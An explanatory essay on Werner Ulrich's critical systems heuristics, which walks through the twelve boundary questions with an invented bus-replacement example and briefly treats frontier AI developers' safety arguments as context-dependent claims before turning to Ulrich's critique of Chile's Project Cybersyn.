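# Ulrich's Twelve Boundary Questions, and What They Ask of a Frontier AI Developer's Safety Argument

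## Boundary judgements and where the twelve questions came from

Critical systems heuristics (CSH) is a method for finding out what people take for granted when they propose a plan, judge a result or call something an improvement. Werner Ulrich, a Swiss social scientist and philosopher, set it out in 1983 in a book on social planning. Its main tool is a list of twelve questions about whose interests a plan serves, who controls it, whose knowledge counts in it, and who speaks for people who are affected by it but had no part in it. Users ask each question twice, once about what is the case and once about what ought to be.

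Ulrich's *A Brief Introduction to Critical Systems Heuristics (CSH)* explains each word of the name. Heuristics, from the Greek verb for finding, are aids to discovery for problems too ill-defined to calculate. The approach has to be critical because there is no single right way to decide what the problem is or what would improve matters. It borrows from systems thinking because to call a change an improvement, one must have in mind some whole that it improves. The method has a modest following. Hutcheson, Morton and Blair (2023), in *Critical Systems Heuristics*, searched a large index of academic literature for its name and found 111 documents, 77 of which met their criteria for review. The same search for soft systems methodology, a better-known technique for working with conflicting views of a problem, returned 1,250.

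### A claim and its context

Suppose a town changes its bus timetable. Morning buses now run every ten minutes instead of every twenty, but the last two buses of the evening have gone. A man who takes the bus to his office says the service has improved. His neighbour, who cleans offices until ten at night, says it has got worse. They agree on the facts, and could still disagree after seeing every statistic the bus company holds, because each judges the service by the journey they need to make.

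"The service has improved" is a claim. Ulrich uses the word for any assertion or suggestion that somebody puts forward as relevant and valid, including problem definitions, proposed solutions, measures of success and statements about what is morally right. A boundary judgement is a decision about which facts and values count in assessing a claim. People make such decisions without noticing, as the commuter did when he left the night out. His boundary judgements together make up his reference system. *Critical Systems Heuristics* (Ulrich and Reynolds, 2020) defines a reference system as the context that matters when someone weighs the merits and defects of a proposition. In CSH, one full set of answers to the twelve questions describes one reference system.

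Ulrich and Martin Reynolds, a systems researcher at the Open University who has used CSH in the field, argue that any description of a situation already selects from it. The situation therefore offers no independent test, and one can only compare one map of it with another. On this view, the neighbours could not settle the matter by looking at the bus service itself. They could still use a passenger count to refute a false figure about the 7.40 bus, but not to decide whether the 7.40 is the bus to look at.

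In a reply to a reader of his article *Assessing assumptions about boundaries with critical systems heuristics*, Ulrich argues more generally that nobody is in a position to say what the relevant context must include, partly because nobody has the complete picture and partly because "the right context" depends on what ought to count. People with different interests therefore tend to talk past one another, but they can at least discover that they are talking about different contexts, which Ulrich considers a gain even if they don't reach agreement. He is more critical of people who make claims without stating their reference system. He says they either cannot state it, and so do not really know what they are talking about, or choose not to, and so risk claiming too much.

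### Partial in two senses

Ulrich holds that every claim is partial in both senses of the word, which Easterbrook (2012) explains in lecture slides as "incomplete" and "favouring a particular viewpoint". The commuter's claim is incomplete because it covers the morning and leaves out the night, and it favours a viewpoint because it suits commuters better than cleaners.

The two senses are linked because, as Ulrich and Reynolds write, selectivity turns into partiality once people act on a map or a design. The commuter's omission does no harm in conversation, but if the bus company plans next year's service on the same view, his neighbour will have to walk home. Ulrich and Reynolds think selection is unavoidable, so they ask only that people handle it carefully and let others see it.

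Ulrich gives the example of planners who want to introduce new crops in an underprivileged region of Guyana. The crops may help some families but do nothing for others, or even harm them. A resident who doubts the plan can challenge it just by asking who in the region has the means and skills to adopt the new method, without having to predict the results better than the specialists do. Asking this shows that the plan makes an assumption about whom it is for, and that other assumptions are possible. Ulrich says that experts and lay people are equals on such points. That seems right for the question of whom to count, though an agronomist's answer is still worth more on whether the crop will survive a dry year.

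Ulrich would not draw the line there, because he holds a stronger thesis: all of a claim's selectivity amounts to boundary judgements. In his view, if planners agree that a side effect matters but misjudge it through ignorance or faulty reasoning, they have in effect excluded it from their reference system. This thesis is practical because it lets people use one list of questions to look for every kind of weakness. But those weaknesses can need different remedies. If the bus company meant to count its night passengers and the counter was broken, the remedy is a new count, whereas if the company decided that night passengers did not matter, the remedy is an argument about what a bus service is for. Ulrich describes both as exclusions, so a user of the method still has to find out which occurred.

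### Facts, values and boundaries

Ulrich draws facts, values and boundary judgements as the corners of what he calls the "eternal triangle". A change in any one of them alters the other two, as the bus timetable shows.

If the commuter widens his boundary from weekday mornings to the whole week, new facts become relevant, such as how many people travel after nine and what a taxi costs them. His values shift too, because he now has to consider whether people can get home as well as how long he waits. Values also affect which facts matter and where the boundary falls. Someone who believes that public transport should first serve those with no alternative will want to know which households own a car, and will draw the boundary to include people who have stopped travelling and so appear in no passenger count. A new fact can change both the boundary and the values. If the company reveals that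 it paid for the extra morning buses by cutting the evening ones, the commuter can hardly go on treating evenings as a separate subject, and he has to weigh ten minutes of his own time against his neighbour's journey.

Ulrich calls the deliberate use of this dependence systemic triangulation, which means looking at each corner in the light of the other two. He adds that "That fact is not relevant" sounds like a factual statement but expresses a judgement about what ought to count. Conversely, an observer can try to establish as a matter of fact which values are at work in a plan, whatever the observer thinks of them. This is why the "is" and "ought" versions of the twelve questions each cover both facts and values.

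### Churchman's conditions

The list of twelve questions has a precursor in the work of C. West Churchman (1913–2004), an American philosopher who taught at Berkeley and helped found operations research, the mathematical study of how organisations should run their activities. According to the University of California's memorial page, his moral seriousness came from his Quaker schooling and his study of ethics, and he was convinced that a management system is ethically deficient if it does nothing to better society.

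Churchman (1962), in *On Inquiring Systems*, started from the principle that nobody can properly design a part until they have estimated the desirable properties of the whole. His main example was a factory, where the best purchasing policy depends on how managers schedule production, and the best schedule depends on how they deploy labour. An engineer who perfects the schedule while holding everything else fixed may find that it works worse than the old one once the marketing changes. Churchman added that most students of production doubted whether manufacturing could ever be treated separately from the rest of the firm. His principle leads to the problem that occupied Ulrich, because a designer who must begin from the whole needs to know where the whole ends.

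In *The Design of Inquiring Systems* (1971) Churchman listed nine conditions that something must meet to be a purposeful system. The Open University's *Managing complexity*, a course text, summarises them:

1. The system has a purpose.
2. It has a measure of performance.
3. There is a client whose interests it serves.
4. It has parts with purposes of their own, which together produce its performance.
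5. It has an environment, both social and ecological.
6. A decision-maker can change the performance of the parts and so of the whole.
7. A designer influences the decision-maker.
8. The designer aims to maximise the system's value to the client.
9. There is a built-in guarantee that the purpose can be achieved.

Eight years later, in *The Systems Approach and Its Enemies*, Churchman sorted these conditions into three groups, each built around a social role, and added a fourth group to make twelve "planning categories". The first nine categories correspond approximately to the earlier conditions. Ulrich kept this arrangement and named each group after the kind of influence it describes.

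| Churchman's categories (1979) | Ulrich's heading | Ulrich's categories |
|---|---|---|
| Client, purpose, measure of performance | Motivation | Beneficiary, purpose, measure of improvement |
| Decision-maker, components, environment | Control | Decision-maker, resources, decision environment |
| Planner, implementation, guarantor | Knowledge | Expert, expertise, guarantor |
| Systems philosophers, enemies of the systems approach, significance | Legitimacy | Witness, emancipation, worldview |

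### What Ulrich changed

Ulrich was born in Bern in 1948. He took doctorates in economics and social sciences at Fribourg in 1975, then went to Berkeley to study with Churchman. There he earned another doctorate, in philosophy, in 1980 and wrote much of *Critical Heuristics of Social Planning* (1983). From 1981 he worked as a policy analyst for the canton of Bern while teaching at Fribourg, so he was himself a government expert when he argued that experts have no special authority over boundaries. *Can We Secure Future-Responsive Management Through Systems Thinking and Design?* lists both affiliations, the cantonal one being the evaluation office of the health and welfare department.

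Ulrich's largest change to Churchman's list is in the last row of the table, where he replaced rival outlooks with people affected by a system but not involved in it. Churchman called these outlooks "enemies". He meant politics, morality, religion and aesthetics, ways of seeing the world that do not aim at the whole, and he wanted systems thinkers to know them and even love them. Ulrich and Reynolds explain that Churchman's last three categories are ideas for reflecting on what a systems approach means in general, and do not help to map any particular system. With Ulrich's replacements, one can ask who speaks for the night passengers, what chance they have to reject the company's premises, and whose idea of a better service prevailed.

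His philosophical influences explain some of this. He took the idea of critique as an examination of what one presupposes from Immanuel Kant, and he grounded the twelve categories in a reconstruction of part of Kant's theory of knowledge. Ulrich and Reynolds tell practitioners not to worry about that derivation, since anyone who tries the questions will see that they make a difference. Using the questions can show that they are useful, but not that the list is complete or that there should be twelve rather than ten. Readers who do not accept the Kantian argument therefore have good reason to treat the number as a convenience.

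Ulrich's other debt is to American pragmatism, and in particular to Charles Peirce's 1878 proposal that our idea of a thing consists in the practical effects we conceive it to have. Peirce was thinking mainly of science, where a hypothesis means the experimental results it leads us to expect. Ulrich applies the principle to plans and policies, so that understanding the claim "the service has improved" means asking what would follow, and for whom, if people acted on it. Unlike Peirce, he also uses this test to judge whether a claim is valid.

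Ulrich disagreed with his teacher, Churchman, about completeness. Churchman's remedy for a narrow view was to "sweep in" more and more of the world until the planner approached a view of the whole system. Flood and Ulrich (1990) object that this ideal, taken literally, would require systems thinkers to know everything and to know that their knowledge is valid. Unattainability alone would be a weak objection, because an unreachable ideal can still guide people, and Ulrich keeps this one for that purpose. *Some difficulties of ecological thinking, considered from a critical systems perspective* (1993) calls comprehensiveness a necessary idea that nobody can realise. Ulrich worried about planners who believe they have realised it and then claim a superior understanding that they do not have.

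Ulrich therefore changed the standard. He considers a claim good if its author deals openly with the fact that complete justification is unavailable. One can still widen or narrow the context to see what changes, but the purpose is to show what any given boundary leaves out. An obvious worry is that the bus company could openly admit that it has not considered night passengers and cut their buses anyway. Ulrich and Reynolds partly answer this by requiring more than disclosure. One must also ask what the boundary means for everyone it affects and whether that is defensible. Who then decides is a matter for legitimate public procedures, and Ulrich is explicit that no method can replace them. What happens to the night passengers therefore depends a good deal on whether such procedures exist.

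### Safety arguments as claims

Ulrich wrote for social planners, but his definition of a claim applies beyond planning. A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that builds AI models at or near the limit of what such models can currently do. A safety argument is the reasoning such a company publishes to show that a model's risks are acceptable. A safety case is a structured safety argument that ties each step to evidence and limits the conclusion to a stated use. Both are claims in Ulrich's sense, because the developer presents them as relevant and valid and as grounds for action, usually the release of the model. Like "the service has improved", "this model is safe to release" depends on a context, because somebody has decided which harms to test for, whose losses to count and what level of risk to call acceptable. A safety case makes part of that context explicit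 by stating the use it covers, but the stated use alone does not show who bears the risks or who spoke for those people.

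## The twelve questions, one by one

Ulrich's twelve questions fall into four groups of three, one group for each source of influence. In each group, the first question is about people in a particular role, the second is about what matters to them, and the third is about a difficulty that follows, usually because people's concerns compete or cannot be fully satisfied. Ulrich and Reynolds speak of roles because one person or organisation may hold several at once.

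| Source of influence | Role | Concern | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | 1. Beneficiary: whose interests does the system serve? | 2. Purpose: what is it for, judging by its consequences? | 3. Measure of improvement: what test shows that the consequences add up to an improvement? |
| Control | 4. Decision-maker: who can change that test, or controls what success depends on? | 5. Resources: which conditions of success does the decision-maker control? | 6. Decision environment: which conditions of success does the decision-maker not control? |
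| Knowledge | 7. Expert: who supplies knowledge and skill? | 8. Expertise: what counts as relevant knowledge? | 9. Guarantor: what do the involved rely on as assurance of improvement? |
| Legitimacy | 10. Witness: who speaks for people who are affected but not involved? | 11. Emancipation: what lets the affected reject the premises and promises of the involved? | 12. Worldview: whose idea of improvement prevails, and what becomes of the others? |

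These are the "is" questions. Each has an "ought" version that asks what should be the case. "System" means the plan, service or arrangement someone is examining. The first nine questions concern the involved, who supply the system's purpose, control or knowledge. The last three concern the affected, who bear its consequences without taking part.

The wording of the questions has changed. Ulrich's 1987 and 2000 checklists state each question in two parts. The second part begins "That is" and defines the first, and Ulrich stresses that this definition matters more than the label. In 2010 Ulrich and Reynolds published a shorter table without the definitions, which changed the meaning of some questions. They altered the table slightly in 2020.

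### The example: a bus line and some vans

One invented case illustrates all twelve questions. A city replaces a bus line with vans that people book by phone. The line had 2,000 regular riders, who waited 15 minutes on average. Now 1,700 of them wait 9 minutes on average. The other 300 cannot book because they are deaf, have no phone or do not speak the operator's language, so they walk for 60 minutes. The city's transport director announces that the average wait has fallen from 15 minutes to 9, and a riders' association objects. The "is" answers below come from the city's conduct, and the "ought" answers come from the association.

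### Motivation: questions 1 to 3

The director's announcement names "our bus riders" as the beneficiaries, but 300 of them can no longer ride. A usable "is" answer to question 1 names groups that somebody could find and count. In this case, those groups are the 1,700 people who can book and the van company, which has a five-year contract. The association thinks the beneficiaries ought to be all 2,000 former riders.

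The newer wording makes the gap harder to see. The question in the older checklist is whose interests are served, but Ulrich and Reynolds ask who the "intended beneficiary" is. The city intended to serve everyone, so an official could answer the newer question truthfully without mentioning who lost out. BetterEvaluation's *Critical system heuristics*, an online guide for people who assess public programmes, keeps the old label "client". That label can also mislead, because in ordinary speech the client is whoever pays, which here would be the city.

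Question 2 is about purpose, which the older checklist defines as consequences. Under that definition, which follows the pragmatist test Ulrich took from Peirce, the purpose of the vans is what they bring about. Copying out the city's mission statement therefore doesn't answer the question, though it would be an acceptable answer under the newer wording, which lacks the definition. But the older definition would also make the hour's walk part of the purpose, even though nobody closed the bus line to make people walk. It seems best to record the stated purpose and the main consequences side by side. The city wanted shorter waits, and it got them for 1,700 people, while 300 lost their transport. The association thinks the purpose should be that people without a car can reach the shops and the clinic.

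Question 3 concerns the measure of improvement, the test somebody uses to judge the consequences as a whole. The city counts only the passengers the vans carry, so its mean wait falls from 15 minutes to 9. The association counts all 2,000 former riders and treats a minute of walking like a minute of waiting. Its mean is (1,700 × 9 + 300 × 60) / 2,000, or 16.65 minutes, so by that measure the service has got worse. Both figures are correct, and further measurement would not settle which one the city should use.

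The association's figure also rests on boundary judgements. Someone who thinks walking is less of a burden than waiting could discount the hour's walk, and if it counted for less than 49 minutes, the vans would again score better than the bus. A mean can also conceal some people's long journeys. If 100 of the 300 found a way to book, the mean would fall to 14.1, better than the bus, while 200 people still walked for an hour. The association might therefore want a second test, such as that no journey to the clinic takes longer than 30 minutes. A usable answer to question 3 specifies who is counted and what result would amount to failure. "Better mobility" is not a usable answer because no result could contradict it.

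In *Critically Systemic Discourse* (2001), an article for designers of information systems, Ulrich asks how one can determine "whether and in what way" the consequences amount to an improvement. In most versions, the question is how one can determine *that* they do. The 2001 wording is safer because it leaves open that there may be no improvement.

### Control: questions 4 to 6

Question 4 changed more than any other in this group. In the older checklist, the decision-maker is whoever can change the measure of improvement. Ulrich and Reynolds instead ask who controls the conditions of success. In the city, the decision-maker under the older wording is the council's transport committee, which decides which figures the service must report each year and so could replace 9 with 16.65 without moving any vans. Under the newer wording it is the transport director, who holds the budget and manages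 the contract.

Both wordings have merit. Whoever sets the measure decides what everyone else will work towards, and outsiders easily overlook that power because it doesn't appear in the budget. But a committee can adopt a good new measure and have no means of meeting it. The newer wording also brings question 4 close to question 5. Question 4 then asks who controls the conditions of success, and question 5 asks which conditions that party controls, so it is easy to reason in a circle. With the older wording, question 5 adds something new. A careful user answers question 4 both ways and notes any difference. In this case, the committee accepts a figure that it could change, and the director has never had to produce another one. The association thinks the committee should keep its power over the measure but give two of its seats to riders. It is easy to wrongly name the most senior person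 in sight, such as the mayor, who signed the announcement but decided nothing.

Question 5 is about resources, which include more than money. The older definition covers every condition of success that those involved can control, and Ulrich and Reynolds include less tangible things such as access to networks of influence. Which conditions count depends on the answer to question 3. If success means short waits for passengers carried, the conditions are vans, drivers and routing software. If it means serving all former riders, they also include a way to book without a phone. The director controls the number of vans, but the contract leaves the booking rules to the company. The association thinks the director ought to control those rules.

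Question 6 covers the decision environment, meaning the remaining conditions of success, which the decision-maker does not control. They include traffic, the number of residents who own a phone, and the booking rules, though the rules belong here only because the city signed away control of them. An answer can therefore make a choice look unavoidable, and people in charge have an interest in describing things as beyond their control. That may be why the older definition mentions the viewpoint of those not involved. A usable answer explains why the decision-maker does not control each condition.

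In the "ought" mode, question 6 asks which conditions of success should be outside the decision-maker's control. Ulrich and Reynolds want such limits for the sake of accountability. If the people in charge controlled every relevant factor, everybody else would depend on them entirely, and nothing could stop a well-meant system that had begun to do harm. Expertise is among the things they think a decision-maker should not control alone. The association applies the same reasoning to the figures, and wants the city auditor to count the former riders so that the director cannot choose the flattering number. Ulrich and Reynolds also write that in an ideal world the beneficiary, decision-maker, expert and witness would converge. A cooperative that riders owned and ran would come close, but it would have few outsiders to check it, so this convergence is hard to combine with accountability.

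### Knowledge: questions 7 to 9

Question 7 has come to cover more kinds of experts. In the 2001 version, it is about who takes part as a professional, such as a system designer, researcher or consultant. By 2005 Ulrich had widened this to a "professional or further expert" who contributes experience as well as expertise. In the newer table, the question is who provides relevant knowledge and skills. The city relied on its planners and a software firm. The drivers of the old bus knew who got on at each stop and who needed help with the step, so they qualify under the wider wording but not the narrow one. The association thinks the city should have asked them. When answering in the "is" mode, it helps to look for people whose advice changed the plan, because a long list of consulted specialists may include many whom nobody listened to.

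Question 8 concerns what counts as relevant knowledge, and an answer such as "transport engineering" only repeats question 7. A more useful answer lists the kinds of evidence the city accepted and any it set aside. The city accepted booking records and a model of travel times. Booking records don't include anyone who failed to book, so the 300 were missing from the data from the start. The association thinks the reasons people cannot book should count as knowledge too. In 2010 Ulrich and Reynolds asked for "relevant new knowledge and skills", and in 2020 they dropped the word "new". This is an improvement, because a literal reader could have left out the drivers' knowledge, which was old.

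A guarantor, in question 9, is whatever the involved rely on as assurance that the improvement will come about. It need not be a person or a legal guarantee. Ulrich's examples are expert consensus, stakeholder involvement, the experience and intuition of those involved, and political support. None of these can make success certain. In his article on information systems, Ulrich argues that no such system can be designed to guarantee its own results, and the same seems true of plans.

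Ulrich and Reynolds warn of false guarantors, such as expertise that is incomplete or incompetent, or an authority that allows for no uncertainty and no other point of view. Suppose the city had treated a month's trial, in which 200 volunteers booked vans and waited 9 minutes on average, as assurance about both waiting times and access. The trial would be good evidence about waiting times but no evidence about access, since everyone in it had managed to book. To answer question 9 usefully, the city therefore has to say what it relied on and for which part of its claim. The association thinks the assurance ought to come from a count at the former bus stops three months after the change.

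The question in the newer table is about assurances of "successful implementation", while the one in the older checklist is about a guarantee that improvement will be achieved. The older wording is preferable here because an implementation can succeed without improving anything. If the vans arrive on schedule and the company meets every term of its contract, the city has a successful implementation and a mean of 16.65 minutes.

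### Legitimacy: questions 10 to 12

The last three questions are about the 300. They had no say in the plan, they supplied no knowledge for it, and it does not serve them.

In question 10, a witness is someone who speaks for people in that position. The councillor for the district says she represents all its residents, but she has met none of the people who walk. A usable answer names a person or body and explains how they know what the affected people want. The association thinks the city should invite a local organisation of deaf people, and a translator for those the operator could not understand.

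In the older checklist, question 10 has two parts: who counts as a legitimate stakeholder, and who argues for those who cannot speak for themselves, such as future generations and non-human nature. The newer version is about people who are "negatively affected by but not involved with" the system, which is more specific and prevents a user from answering with contented bystanders. But the user must already know that somebody is worse off. The director believes that nobody is, so he would have no one to name in answer to the newer question, while the older one would still require him to say whom he recognises as having a stake. The 2001 version also lists disabled people among those who cannot speak for themselves. Other versions do not, which seems right, because it is a misuse of the question to find a spokesman for people who could speak. A deaf rider, for example, can argue her own case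 if the council hires an interpreter.

"Emancipation" in question 11 has a modest meaning. It is the chance for the 300 to reject both the city's assumption that everyone can phone and its promise of shorter waits. The city held a public hearing after it had signed the contract, and it offered a complaints service that people reach by phone.

The question in the older checklist is what *secures* the emancipation of the affected, and nothing in the city's arrangements does. In the newer one, the question is what opportunities their interests have for "expression and freedom from the worldview" of the system. A lenient reader might give the city credit for the hearing, which was an opportunity for expression, although the question also covers freedom. The stricter reading guards better against the most likely mistake, treating consultation as emancipation. A usable answer describes a procedure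 whose result could go against the city. The association proposes an independent panel with the power to keep the bus running until all former riders can use the vans.

Question 12 concerns worldview, here a general idea of what counts as an improvement. The director thinks public transport exists to carry passengers quickly and cheaply, while the association thinks it exists so that nobody is stranded. In the older checklist, the user states which worldview determines the outcome, which others were considered, and how they were reconciled. The newer question is what space there is for reconciling them. The city could answer that it holds a transport forum twice a year, without mentioning that the director's view prevailed at every meeting. Reconciling the two views doesn't require agreement. The committee might keep the vans for most journeys and run one bus in the morning and one in the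 afternoon, even if each side still thinks the other misunderstands what transport is for. The association thinks the committee should at least have put the two views to a vote.

### Why each question comes twice

The twelve "is" answers make an actual map of the van service, and the twelve "ought" answers make an ideal map. A reader with only the actual map would learn that the city counts passengers carried, but might see nothing wrong with that, because few people notice a boundary until somebody proposes another. The ideal map alone would show what the association wants but nothing about how the service currently runs. Ulrich therefore holds that one can fully appreciate how selective a boundary judgement is only by comparing the two sets of answers. He expects them to differ often and treats each difference as a sign of an unresolved issue.

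The "is" and "ought" modes each cover both facts and values, although Ulrich blurs this in his article for researchers by matching "is" with facts and "ought" with values. "The city values average speed" is an "is" answer about a value, and one can check it against the committee's minutes. "The number of failed bookings should count" is an "ought" answer about a fact.

The ideal map always reflects somebody's standard. A commuter who books a van every morning could draw up a different map from the association's, using exactly the city's measure of improvement. When the association finds a gap between "is" and "ought", it has found that the service falls short of the association's own standard. Whether that is a fault in the service depends on whether others accept the standard, so anyone using the questions has to say whose standard it is.

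Ulrich and Reynolds suggest answering the "ought" questions first, as Reynolds did when he drew up an ideal map for an evaluation in Botswana. In their experience, most people find it easier to say what they hope for than to analyse what is there, and strangers in a group come to trust one another in the process. They add that evaluators who have already declared their standard cannot pretend to be neutral when they turn to the facts. The risk is that someone who starts from a grievance may read every "is" answer as confirming it. Citing a document for each "is" answer offers some protection, because opponents can then check the answer.

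### How one answer changes the others

Suppose the committee accepts the association's answer to question 3 and counts all former riders. The 300 then become beneficiaries (question 1). A way to book without a phone becomes a condition of success, so the director has to take the booking rules back from the company. This moves the rules from the decision environment to the resources (questions 5 and 6). The booking records are no longer enough evidence (question 8), the old bus drivers have something to contribute (question 7), and the trial with volunteers no longer counts as a guarantor (question 9).

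Question 10 also needs a new answer, because somebody will be outside the boundary however far the committee widens it. Once the 300 are beneficiaries, the people affected without being involved may be residents of the narrow streets where extra vans now stop, or passengers in another district whose bus service loses the money.

Because the answers depend on one another, Ulrich and Reynolds say that users can begin with whichever question seems easiest or most relevant, though they recommend that beginners follow the order of the table. Their own illustration begins with purpose and then moves to whose purpose it is. One pass is rarely enough, whatever the order. Someone who answers the questions once, from 1 to 12, will probably have one group of people in mind for question 1 and another for question 9.

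### Four uses

Ulrich distinguishes four uses of the questions and gives each a guiding question.

The guiding question for ideal mapping is "What is our vision?" Ideal mapping is the only use of the twelve questions that needs no "is" answers. It suits the start of a joint project, because people agree on ideals more readily than on particular ends and means. The director and the association could probably agree that a resident without a car should be able to reach the clinic, which would give them a common starting point for an argument about vans.

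In evaluation, users ask "What is our assessment of the situation?" and compare the actual map with an ideal map they have already stated. The service fails against the association's ideal map on who benefits and on what secures the position of those affected. The association can publish its map with this verdict so that readers with a different ideal can see where the verdict would change.

Reframing starts from the question "What other context might be relevant?" Users try a different reference system to see what else they notice. Suppose somebody treats the vans as a matter of health care. Missed clinic appointments then become evidence, the doctors become experts, and the health authority becomes a possible source of money. The city and the association had been arguing about minutes, and neither had thought of the appointments. Ulrich recommends reframing when people are unsure about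 ends and means or have competing ideas of improvement.

The guiding question for a challenge is "Don't you claim too much?" A challenge is for dealing with people who will not disclose their boundary judgements or who impose them by means other than argument. At the hearing, a member of the association might ask the director whether the 9 minutes include people who could not book. The other uses work best when everybody cooperates, but a challenge does not require the director's goodwill. Ulrich considers that essential, because otherwise the method would amount to asking those in charge to examine themselves.

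None of the four uses yields the correct boundary. Ulrich and Reynolds write that the questions are meant to reveal boundaries and keep them open to review, and that treating them as a way to settle boundaries is a frequent misunderstanding of CSH. A planner who completed both maps and then declared the matter settled would have misused the questions.

### Experts and lay people

The challenge at the hearing works only if a rider has the standing to question a transport planner. Ulrich treats experts and lay people as equals because nobody can justify a boundary judgement by superior theoretical knowledge, and so nobody can dismiss its critics for lacking that knowledge. The city's planners know far more about routing than any rider does. But they can't use routing theory to determine whether the average should include people who cannot book, so a planner who says it shouldn't is giving his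 opinion as a citizen.

A reader who commented on Ulrich's article recalled his example of an engineer who assures the inhabitants of a valley that a new dam will benefit all of them economically. Somebody asks how he knows how the gains will be distributed. He doesn't know, and has only assumed that everyone will gain. The question is a good one, and it shows that the engineer has made a claim outside his field. It doesn't show that experts and lay people are equal, because an economist might still forecast the distribution better than the inhabitants.

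This points to the main objection, that foreseeing consequences takes expertise. Consequences come up throughout the list, and the older checklist uses them to define both purpose and the measure of improvement. It is hard to judge where a boundary should fall without knowing what it would exclude. A rider who knows nothing about how the software assigns vans, for example, cannot tell that bookings from outlying streets may come last in the rush hour.

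Ulrich and Reynolds concede that clarifying consequences can take careful inquiry, sometimes with professional help, but they do not want to reserve the questions for situations where such help is available. Ordinary knowledge is often enough. They suggest that someone who knows roughly that burning fuel affects the climate already has reason to reconsider what "improvement" means in traffic policy.

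Ulrich also replies more directly that a challenger only has to show that another boundary was possible, and he illustrates this with the new crops in Guyana. A tentative question, openly presented as a personal view, is enough. The rider at the hearing can ask about people who could not book, even without knowing that there are 300 of them. The director must then include them or give a reason for leaving them out, and he will not find that reason in his planners' technical knowledge.

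This succeeds as a defence of the challenge because the challenger asserts so little. It does not extend to evaluation, where somebody has to say how good or bad the service is. On Ulrich's account another boundary is always possible, so pointing one out cannot by itself count against a plan. How much the omission matters depends on what people find when they look. If only 20 riders had been unable to book, the mean over all former riders would have been 9.51 minutes, and the city could have sent taxis for those 20. With 300 the whole gain disappears. Counting these riders takes access to data and some skill. The challenger also has to think of the missing boundary. Most people will think of the riders who cannot book when they read Question 10, but no list of general questions will lead a lay person to a danger that only specialists have heard of.

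Equality also requires that lay people can understand the questions. A student who had used them in interviews for a master's project told Ulrich that people appreciated the idea but found the questions wordy and inaccessible. He answered that the questions need their length to define each category, and that most people can use the short versions once they understand the intent. BetterEvaluation advises evaluators to rephrase the vocabulary for each setting. That is sensible, but the history of the list shows that rephrasing a question can easily change its meaning. If an interviewer replaced question 11 with "Were you able to comment on the plan?", anyone who had spoken at the city's hearing would say yes, including people who still had to walk home.

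## Ulrich's own cases: economic planning in Chile and health planning in Puget Sound

Ulrich's *Critical Heuristics of Social Planning* (1983) ends with two case studies. In a review of the book, Elstob (1998) identifies them as Project Cybersyn, a computer network for managing nationalised industry in Chile from 1971 to 1973, and the 1976 Health Systems Plan for Central Puget Sound, the area around Seattle. Elstob doesn't describe how the health plan defined its beneficiaries or its measure of improvement, what Ulrich's ideal map contained, or what the comparison exposed, so the Chilean case has to show how Ulrich worked. He published a separate critique of Cybersyn in 1981, a defender of the project later answered him, and the historian Eden Medina has reconstructed what the project team did.

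### What the team built

In 1970 Chileans elected Salvador Allende, a socialist who promised to transform the economy by constitutional means. Medina's *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (2006) presents Cybersyn as a tool for regulating the growing state sector during that transition. By the end of 1971 the government had taken over all the major mining firms and 68 other companies. Fewer than a quarter of the firms it acquired in the first year had been on its own list of firms to take over, partly because workers sometimes seized their factories without waiting for the president. The government ran these firms through appointed managers called interventors. According to Medina, it divided these posts equally among the political parties, whether or not a party had enough competent people.

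Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer, held the third-highest post in CORFO, the state development agency in charge of nationalisation. In July 1971 he wrote to Stafford Beer, a British consultant who applied cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, to managing companies. Beer arrived in Santiago that November with his viable system model, which he had derived from the human nervous system. He believed that every stable organisation has the same five levels. The lower three handle daily operations. The upper two plan ahead and set the overall direction, and they intervene in daily operations only when the lower levels cannot cope. In a Chilean state firm, the individual plants were at the bottom and the interventor was at the top. Beer thought the same pattern recurred at every scale, from a single plant to the whole government.

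Engineers visited factories, drew a flow chart of each one's operations, chose about five critical variables, such as energy use or raw materials consumed, and set a normal range for each. Every firm sent its figures by telex once a day to a computer in Santiago, where a program discarded the normal values and flagged the others. A warning went first to the firm's interventor alone, who had a fixed time to solve the problem. If he failed, staff alerted the committee for that branch of industry, and after that the management of CORFO. The engineers decided how long each firm should have, and Beer called this "designing freedom".

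One of the variables was "social unease", which the engineers measured as the share of employees absent on a given day. Suppose the normal range ends at 10 per cent and 60 of a textile mill's 400 workers stay at home. Absence is then 15 per cent, so the interventor receives a warning. If the workers are still at home when his time runs out, the textile committee receives one too.

Medina describes four components, which reached very different stages.

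| Component | Function | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| Cybernet | Telex network linking state firms with Santiago | The only component the government used regularly |
| Cyberstride | Programs that looked for unusual values and trends in production figures | First printout in March 1972 |
| CHECO | Simulator for testing economic policies | Never passed the experimental stage |
| Opsroom | Room with seven chairs and wall screens, where officials would make decisions | Prototype finished in December 1972, never operational |

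The network proved useful in October 1972, when the opposition led a national strike to bring down the government. Officials used the telex machines to find out which roads were open and where fuel was needed, and exchanged about 2,000 messages a day. A senior CORFO official credited the network with enabling the government to coordinate 200 loyal trucks while 40,000 drivers were on strike. After the strike, the government also received a daily production report based on data a few days old, whereas economic statistics had previously taken six months to collect.

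Beer claimed much more for the project. In a report from that October, he said it aimed to transform all industrial management and make Chilean industry "fully effective in one year". He also argued that the system left firms in almost complete control of their own operations, because nobody above them would hear of a problem until they had had time to deal with it. Allende had asked for this kind of arrangement when the two men met in November 1971, insisting that the system be decentralising, anti-bureaucratic and open to participation by workers. Beer had reserved the top level of his model for Allende, but when he reached it in his explanation, Allende said, "At last, *el pueblo*" (the people).

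### Ulrich's critique

Ulrich called his 1981 paper "A Critique of Pure Cybernetic Reason", after Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason*. Thomas (2006), in *Is the Viable System Model of organization inimical to the concept of human freedom?*, quotes its main passages to answer them. Ulrich starts from Kant's distinction between theoretical reason, which explains what is the case, and practical reason, which helps people decide what ought to be done. He considers the viable system model an exercise in theoretical reason only, because it explains how an organisation stays stable but doesn't help its members choose what the organisation should be for.

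He makes the same point by contrasting control with motivation. A system has intrinsic control if it can keep itself stable through internal and external changes without an outside controller. It has intrinsic motivation if it chooses its own purposes and takes responsibility for the choice. A thermostat can hold a room at 20 degrees through a cold night, but somebody else chose the temperature. Ulrich objects that Beer's ideal of viability combines intrinsic control with extrinsic motivation, so a factory that meets it perfectly still pursues a purpose set from outside.

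Ulrich found that Cybersyn's built-in purpose was "a one-sided efficiency of production". The system might help workers pursue that purpose more effectively, but in his view this only made them "better tools of industrial production", and the designers had missed a chance to make the workplace democratic. He accepted that the government wanted higher output for the sake of democratic socialism, but wrote that the tool itself was closer to "managerial fascism".

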